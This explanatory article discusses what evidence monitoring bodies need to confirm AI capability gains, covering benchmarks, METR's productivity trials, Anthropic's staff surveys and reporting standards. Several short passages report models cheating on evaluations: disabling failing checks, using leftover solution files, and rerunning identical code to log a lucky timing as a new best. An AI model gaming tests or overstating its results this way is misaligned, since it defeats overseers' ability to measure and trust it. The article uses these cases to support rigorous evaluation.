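# Confirming gains in AI capability: what evidence a monitoring body needs before it acts

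## What is a capability gain, and who has to confirm it?

A capability gain is an increase in what an AI model, an AI developer or a state can do, compared with a stated earlier point. Governments watch for such gains because a skill that helps a defender repair software, or a chemist plan a synthesis, can also help an attacker. Monitoring bodies are institutions that track AI capabilities and either act on what they find or advise people who can. They usually hear of a gain early and in rough form, as a test score, a demonstration or a remark by someone inside a company. They have to work out how much of this is true before they take any major action.

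Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes to an official at the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The engineer reports that the company's new model has broken into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without human help, which none of the company's earlier models had managed. The official can file the message, phone the company, demand the test records, ask for access to the model, or take the first steps toward a recall. The official can't tell from the message which of these is right, because the engineer has not mentioned how many attempts the model needed, how long it had, or whether the earlier models got the same chance.

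In late November 2026, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham also pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. He then said publicly that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, set up a Cabinet committee and called for an international agreement. A government can take steps like these on a suspicion, which is how Burnham worded his warning ("it looks like we could be approaching"). An order to stop a training run would have needed stronger evidence.

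### The vocabulary of testing

Most evidence about capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models with set tasks and scoring. The company Scale AI, for example, built a benchmark called DualChem in partnership with the US government's AI testing centre. As FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67%, so a better model could still stand out. Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, a test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them and a real gain may not show in the scores. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the content of widely distributed tests.

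A score applies to one checkpoint, a version of a model saved during or after training. AISI examined one such checkpoint in 2025, a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the version a company sells can differ from the one tested. The score also depends on the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write while attempting a task, which is a rough measure of the computing effort allowed. Working with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models succeed more often at hacking tasks when testers raise that budget. Setting the budget is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through tools, instructions, time and computing power, and testers who do this poorly will underestimate a strong model.

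A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards or official action are due. Choosing that level is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

### Four things that "more capable" can mean

The simplest claim of a capability gain is that a score rose. AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (short hacking exercises in which the model searches for a hidden piece of text) and a larger improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A tester can support this claim without testing any other company's model, but needs results for the old and new models on the same tasks, with comparable budgets and elicitation, and an estimate of how much scores vary by chance.

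A claim that one model has overtaken another depends on measurements of both, each with its own error. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. That finding would stand even if Kimi K3 had beaten every earlier Kimi model by a wide margin. AISI also measures such gaps in time. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Open-weight models had therefore gained on closed ones, which AISI could not have shown from either group's scores alone.

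To confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a monitoring body needs the threshold's written definition as well as a test result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from end to end. Whether that crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If the definition refers to networks with active defenders, success against an undefended simulation doesn't meet it. A model can cross a threshold with a one-point gain in score or remain below it after a large one. EU law uses a proxy that doesn't require a test of ability. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the evidence needed is a count of those operations.

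The last claim, that progress itself sped up, concerns a trend. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. In symbols, if the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from L₀ to

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d).

To use round numbers for illustration, task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 8-fold if it doubles every four. Progress has accelerated if the doubling time, *d*, has fallen. A single model cannot establish this, since one result above the old line may be an early arrival or a lucky measurement. The tester needs a run of models from before and after the supposed change, tested under comparable conditions. The conditions matter because, as AISI showed in later work, lifting the cap on computing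 effort changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A laboratory that raises its computing budgets over time could therefore mistake the effect of larger budgets for acceleration.

The engineer's message, even if every word is accurate, bears on the first of these claims and leaves the other three open.

### Models, developers and states

A report of a capability gain describes a model, but the more important question is often what a developer can do. A company may hold unreleased models stronger than anything it sells and use them to speed up its own research, and tests of its public products would miss this. In October 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. That meant measuring the company's pace of work, which depends on staff, computers and internal tools as well as on any single model.

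Confirming a state's gain is broader still, because it covers the state's developers, its stock of chips, and how far its companies and armed forces have put AI to use. States rarely let a rival inspect these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party", and identifies computing power as promising to check because large data centres are physical, countable and hard to hide. However, a chip count is better evidence of what a state could train than of what its models can do.

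### Who watches, and with what powers

Among the main bodies, the EU AI Office has the strongest powers, since it can demand information from companies, test their models and publish findings. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could only engage companies informally until August 2026. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and that OpenAI,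 Anthropic and Chinese firms were among the recipients of the requests, as TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Office enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should run because, according to Virkkunen, the models have become harder to assess. The rules cover models on the EU market, so they are harder to apply to a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

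The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise the Office. The panel has no power over companies, but it can ask the Commission to request information from one. By simple majority, it can also send the Office a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a particular model. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out the procedure. After receiving an alert, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

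AISI tests models and publishes its findings, but it cannot compel developers to take part and relies on their voluntary cooperation, as the Society for Computers & Law noted in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which made that call, had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, while AISI would continue to supply the technical evidence.

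The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests by agreement. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the Trump administration has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing American and adversary systems. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it gained agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

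It is doubtful that the public will learn much from this testing. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. However, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for evaluating uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it.

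Independent evaluators have no official powers. METR tests models and publishes its findings, often with access and computing credit that the companies supply, and it gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. AP pointed out that the companies can limit that access or skip the evaluation. Epoch AI, a research group, runs benchmarks and publishes estimates of long-run trends, largely from models and data that outsiders can access. It therefore depends less on any company's goodwill, but it also sees less of what companies hold back.

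### From a question to a ban

The mildest step any of these bodies can take is to ask the company a question, which anyone may do and the company may decline to answer. The next is a legally binding demand for documents, which only the AI Office, of the bodies above, can make. After that comes testing, which the AI Office can require and the others must negotiate. Testing is unusual because it intrudes on the company but is also the main way to get better evidence, so a body that waits for proof before testing may never get it.

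Any body that is free to publish can issue a public warning, but a warning is hard to take back. The Commission can take binding measures. It can request that a provider put safeguards in place, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the provider withdraw or recall it. It can back these requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its guide to enforcement of the Act.

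Mistakes do more harm as the monitoring body's steps become more severe. A needless question takes up some of a company's staff time, while a needless recall takes a working product from its customers and makes the next warning harder to believe. Delay also does harm if the gain is real, so the body can reasonably take a mild step on much weaker evidence than it would need for a severe one.

### Leads and confirmations

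A lead is information that justifies looking further. A confirmation is evidence good enough to justify a finding, which is a statement others can rely on that a named gain has happened. EU law makes a similar distinction. The scientific panel may send a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, but the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

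Leads come from many places. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. A developer's own announcement is also a lead, often a good one, but the UN board's scientists say self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. Even a monitoring body's own test score is only a lead until someone has read through what the model did, because a model that cheats can get a high score without having the skill. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

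A capability gain may be real even if nobody has confirmed it. "Unconfirmed" describes the evidence for a gain, and an official who takes it to mean "false" will be slow to react to the gains that matter most.

The engineer's message is a fairly strong lead, since it names a task and comes from someone in a position to know. It justifies writing to the company the same afternoon to ask for the test records, the checkpoint and the token budget. Suppose the company hands these over, and a second team gets the new model to repeat the break-in several times while the older models, given the same budget and equally careful elicitation, keep failing. The official has then established that the new model can do something its predecessors could not. The official would still have to show what a break-in on a simulated network means for real networks before using this finding to call for safeguards.

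## Why is an informal observation not enough?

Between February and June 2025, METR ran an experiment to find out how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a popular code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

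Before they began, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, when it had actually increased the time by 19%. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a 2% increase to a 39% increase (METR, 2026). The slowdown may therefore have been small, but even a 2% increase is far from the 20% saving that the developers estimated.

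An informal observation is an impression, anecdote, demonstration or opinion collected without a fixed method that others could check. The developers' estimates were good informal observations, because they came from experts describing their own recent work who had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Yet they were wrong even about the direction of the effect, so a monitoring body that had only interviewed the developers would have recorded a gain that had not happened.

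The trial covered programmers who knew their projects very well, and the tools have improved a great deal since, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards.

### How the follow-up trial failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

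METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because certain developers and tasks were missing from the trial. By then many developers disliked working without AI, and some refused to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

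A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose that AI saves a developer 5% of the time on each of eight tasks and 90% on each of two others. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer never submits those two tasks, the trial measures 5%. The random draw makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial.

The trial had smaller problems as well. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

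The developers who told METR that AI now made them much faster may well have been right, but METR couldn't take their word for it, because developers in the first trial had also been confident and were wrong. The weakened trial had an advantage over their impressions because METR knew how it had gone wrong. METR had asked participants what they were leaving out, so it could say that the measured time saving was more likely too low than too high.

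### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. A model that could do this might help build a better model, which would help build the next, and progress could become too fast for companies or governments to manage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", on the grounds that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do all the work involved.

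Anthropic had previously relied on what it calls rule-out tests. If a model fails at tasks that a junior researcher can do, it can't replace that researcher. If it passes, it still may not be able to, because research involves much more than the tasks in the test. Opus 4.6 had saturated, or nearly saturated, most of one internal set of research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another set, where Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. A public programming test could still measure improvement, since the model solved only about 21 of its 45 hardest problems on average, but that test covers software repair rather than research. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, though with low confidence.

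The determination therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions). According to the risk report, none believed the model met Anthropic's threshold of a probability above 50%. Staff said the model could not manage itself through a week-long, ambiguous task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

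METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. The most damaging objection in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is about the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. Even a unanimous result would not have ruled out a substantial chance that the model could do the job, so it would have fallen far short of supporting a claim of "very low" risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

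Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel pressure to give the reassuring answer when talking to their employer. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, even though some of the other 11 employees may also have misread the question.

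One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person had clearly answered a different question, and counted the response as a no. METR considered this a significant error in how Anthropic had presented its evidence. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

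The survey's wording may also have biased the answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the stricter level of safeguards that Anthropic might have had to apply, and its opening line described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. METR thought it plausible that both made people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled it out. The main question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both this and the sample size minor issues. Even so, 16 people is a small sample for such a conclusion. If 17% of a company's staff thought that a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

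METR's more general doubt came from its own trial, in which developers had misjudged the effect of AI on work they had just finished. METR was therefore sceptical that employees could judge what a fairly new model would manage after three months of improvements to the software around it. It also thought that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing every researcher, for example if it ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction of research.

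METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 helped to persuade it. So did months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, which helped but were not enough to persuade it. The lack of public reports is itself an informal observation, but it carries more weight than the survey because it reflects the experience of a very large number of users, many of whom would have been glad to announce such a discovery.

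METR was not a fully independent judge, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything from it. METR wants the company's power over future reviews limited to removing sensitive details.

### The same question about stronger models

Anthropic soon had to answer the question again for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. By then the company had rewritten its threshold. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it greatly accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Mythos Preview beat the top human performance thresholds on every task in the old research test, so the test could no longer help rule anything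 out.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions.

In the earlier survey, five of 16 people at first gave Opus 4.6 a real chance of replacing a junior colleague. In the later one, five of 18 said the same of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's published totals rose from none to five, but most of that change came from dropping the follow-up. The raw answers barely changed, even though the two models differed greatly on almost every formal test. Samples this small could easily hide a real shift in opinion, which is another reason not to use them to decide whether a capability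 gain has happened.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean, which keeps a few huge answers from dominating, was about fourfold. Anthropic argued that this did not mean research as a whole was going four times faster, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that staff would have to gain roughly ten times as much as they reported before overall progress doubled. If staff were overestimating the benefit, as METR's developers had in 2025, that would strengthen the company's conclusion. The argument is weaker where it converts individual productivity into overall progress, because that conversion is hard to measure.

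In the first weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, some staff said that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others the credit became harder to assign once investigators had the full timeline. The staff were informed and used the system every day, but their first accounts still overstated what it had done. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the claims in the model's favour. It would therefore have missed cases in which staff had overlooked or played down a contribution.

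Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The main reason for the decision was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic called this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes these determinations, and said the basis for it was "inherently difficult" to make legible. After its index of model capabilities began rising faster, the company also interviewed researchers to establish that people, rather than AI, were responsible, but it could not publish the details.

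Outside testers produced more checkable evidence. They gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with no published solution and counted how many of five key insights it found. It found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. The task was unusually well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could replace a researcher. But someone else could give the same problem to another model and compare the counts.

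In June 2026 Anthropic said that its next model, Mythos 5, was the most capable it had trained but remained well below its human engineers at AI research. METR's tests were consistent with this. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August the company saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research, and that it had a more powerful model it did not intend to release. Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

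The August risk report also included better evidence, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic collected internal problems that its staff had already solved, left out those that Mythos Preview handled reliably, and measured how often each model could find the root cause of the rest. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is a judgement, and outsiders can't rerun the test because the problems are confidential. Still, the test compares several models on a fixed question, and it found that Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, which users might not have guessed.

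In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude was doing. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that the company applied a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, to internal work records such as messages and documents. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic conceded that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. But other developers could apply the same scale to their own records, and Anthropic can repeat the measurement every few months.

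In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not be confident in its answer given those numbers. METR's figure was for an internal model that differed from the one on sale, though Mowshowitz considered the two reasonably close. When the best estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, a general sense that the model can't yet replace senior staff is too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a company is on.

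### Where impressions go wrong

Many informal observations fail because nobody has defined the claim. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display in an hour, when it would have taken a week by hand. The researcher has worked far faster, but may have gained little if the display was never important enough to justify a week's work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who tells an official that AI has tripled their productivity may mean either. This ambiguity may also help explain why the 16 Anthropic employees' estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

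An impression also lacks a proper comparison, because people who have just done a task with AI have to guess how long it would have taken without it. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in the first trial believed something similar at about the same time, but timing their work showed that they were slower with AI. The survey respondents did different work and may have been right about it. Still, similar answers from many people are weak evidence that the answers are true, because those people may share a mistake.

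Informal reports are also selective. People talk about the impressive result and forget the ordinary ones, and those who hear about it rarely learn how many attempts came before. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. The model went on to run about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave the typical time as about 7.58. A manager who saw only the record would have mistaken chance for improvement. A demonstration for officials can mislead in the same way if the company shows its best run.

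The most extreme reports deserve particular care. METR looked closely at the seven people in its survey who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more. Another seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this person had gained in quantity rather than value. It had too little information about the remaining two.

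Even an accurate impression is much less useful if nobody recorded the conditions behind it. Some of the staff experience behind the Opus 4.6 survey was with earlier checkpoints of the model, so staff were not all judging the same thing. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access each person had and for how long. It also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the risk report left that word out. Readers of the report couldn't have known about this limit, and staff who doubted that modest changes would be enough might have answered differently about a large engineering effort.

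Observers often have a stake in the answer. Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold at which it plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place. Its staff know this, and even if they are honest, it can affect what they notice or how they answer a survey whose title mentions the stricter safeguards. Other interests may lead people to overstate gains, since an engineer may be proud of a model and a salesperson may want to impress a client. Evaluators can be biased too. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. METR favors the explanation that they had learned from its earlier trial to correct for overconfidence, but it can't rule out that they corrected too much.

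Finally, outsiders cannot recheck an informal observation. METR could read Anthropic's summaries of its follow-up conversations but could not replay the conversations themselves, and nobody can repeat the months of contact with staff that informed the Responsible Scaling Officer's view of Mythos Preview. If that view is mistaken, no one outside the company can find where it went wrong. By contrast, METR has published the full data from its 2025 trial, so a sceptic can redo the calculation. The next section covers what else an analysis must record before others can verify it.

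### What daily users notice

Anthropic has a serious reply to much of this, which is that models are best at the tasks testers can score automatically, those with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests, but staff reported that it had poor taste in research, misjudged the organisation's priorities and did not check its own work. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked a simple question about how some software handled messages. The model gave a confident answer, then reversed it just as confidently. It ran a test only when the user told it to, and the test showed that the first answer had been right. A person who works with the model all day will see such failures long before anyone builds a benchmark for them. An official who ignored staff and looked only at the saturated tests might conclude that the model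 could already do a researcher's job.

METR makes a similar case for surveys, despite the flaws it found in them. They are cheap, reach many people, are easy for companies to run on their own staff, and can cover questions that no experiment could practically answer. The alternatives have weaknesses too. Benchmarks often cover only the narrow set of tasks that are easy to score, and may overstate what a model does in ordinary use. Randomised trials are expensive, and become more so as doing tasks without AI takes comparatively longer. Records of real-world use are plentiful but hard to interpret, because people choose when to use AI and what for. METR wants AI companies to run better surveys alongside this other evidence. It advises them to ask about the value of work rather than its speed, survey enough people, and prioritise managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the gains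 more soberly than the people using the tools.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR therefore doesn't present the results as a measurement of how much AI helps technical workers in general. A company could learn more by repeating the survey with the same staff every few months and comparing the gains they had expected with those they later reported.

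The second trial also shows what informal observation is good for. METR learned that its results were unreliable largely because participants described the tasks they had held back and the trouble they had recording their time, neither of which would have been obvious from the numbers alone. METR could use these remarks to decide where to look for the error, but not to measure how much AI was speeding participants up.

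A monitoring body can treat the impressions of a company's staff as leads to investigate. If five of 16 employees say that Opus 4.6 might soon replace a junior colleague, but are talked out of this view in private, the body may lose a useful lead. The others said that the model could not manage itself through a week-long, ambiguous task, which is specific enough to test. The body could give the same week-long assignments to the model and to newly hired researchers, and have experienced staff grade the results without knowing who did the work.

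## What makes an analysis verifiable?

An analysis is verifiable if it describes the claim, data, method and uncertainty well enough for an independent person to check or repeat the work. It can still be wrong, but outsiders can find out where. Suppose a monitoring body gives a model the same week-long assignments as newly hired researchers. An official who took no part in the test must be able to follow the reasoning from the assignments to the conclusion, and each gap in the record leaves room for a particular mistake.

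Several bodies have published guidance on what evaluators should write down. In January 2026 the US testing centre, then still called CAISI, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests for comment. It covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), its advice to third-party evaluators on the same kind of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria for what a developer's report should disclose.

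### From the claim to the conclusion

An analysis is verifiable only if its claim could turn out false. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a tester who registers a prediction with an outside body before testing a model on laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because the test is probably easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of expert skill and would call for further testing. A tester who chose the 60% threshold after seeing the score could make almost any result look reassuring.

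The record must name the exact checkpoint tested and the exact version of any earlier model it is compared with. Otherwise a company could report a test of one version and release another. The name may not be enough, because the companies that host a model can run it in ways that change its abilities. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record the host and to compare some early results with published scores, since this comparison can reveal a degraded copy. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a refusal can be counted as a failure even when the model is able to do the task.

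The tasks have to be new to the model, or the tester may mistake memory for skill. Testers can keep their questions private, as Scale AI does. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen. Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their instructions until the model does well on the questions used for the reported score. The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, a tester might explore the model's behaviour on four, tune the instructions and settings on 146, and keep the other 50 for the final run.

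Unless a report lists the tools and the token budget, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a more generous test. The Network also wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and dropped, so that others can judge whether the final set-up was fair.

A score means little without its scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the tester reports the average over all attempts, the model scores about 20%. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

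1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. Both numbers can be useful, but anyone who compares an old model's 20% with a new model's 89% may report a gain that comes entirely from the change of rule. The format of the questions matters too. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't allow for them unless the company documents them. If an AI model does the grading, the tester should also compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

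Testers need to keep a full record of runs, including the failures, because a single success may be luck. Researchers at Princeton studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same AI agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also argues for releasing transcripts. In a customer service test, transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which could not be learned from the final scores. Transcripts also expose cheating, such as when a model gets full marks by finding a solution file left in the test environment or by disabling the check it was failing. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to keep everything the model read and wrote, the grader's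 logs, and the version of the test code.

The analysis should also state its uncertainty, including the part that comes from the analyst's own choices, so that readers don't think the result is more settled than it is. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

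The last part of the record is the set of assumptions used to draw the conclusion from the result. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. One model may clearly beat another on the benchmark even though the evidence is too weak to conclude that it would do so on other similar questions.

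In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded from Claude Opus 4.6's limits in AI research that the risk from the model automating research in any field was very low. This follows only if AI research is among the first dangerous fields a model could automate. METR thought this was probably true but said Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly, ideally with evidence from several sciences. If an assumption like this is left unstated, readers may not notice that there is anything to dispute.

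### Where the guidance stops

An evaluator could follow all of the Network's advice and still draw an unsupported conclusion, because the document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing AI agents. Neither this document nor the American draft is binding.

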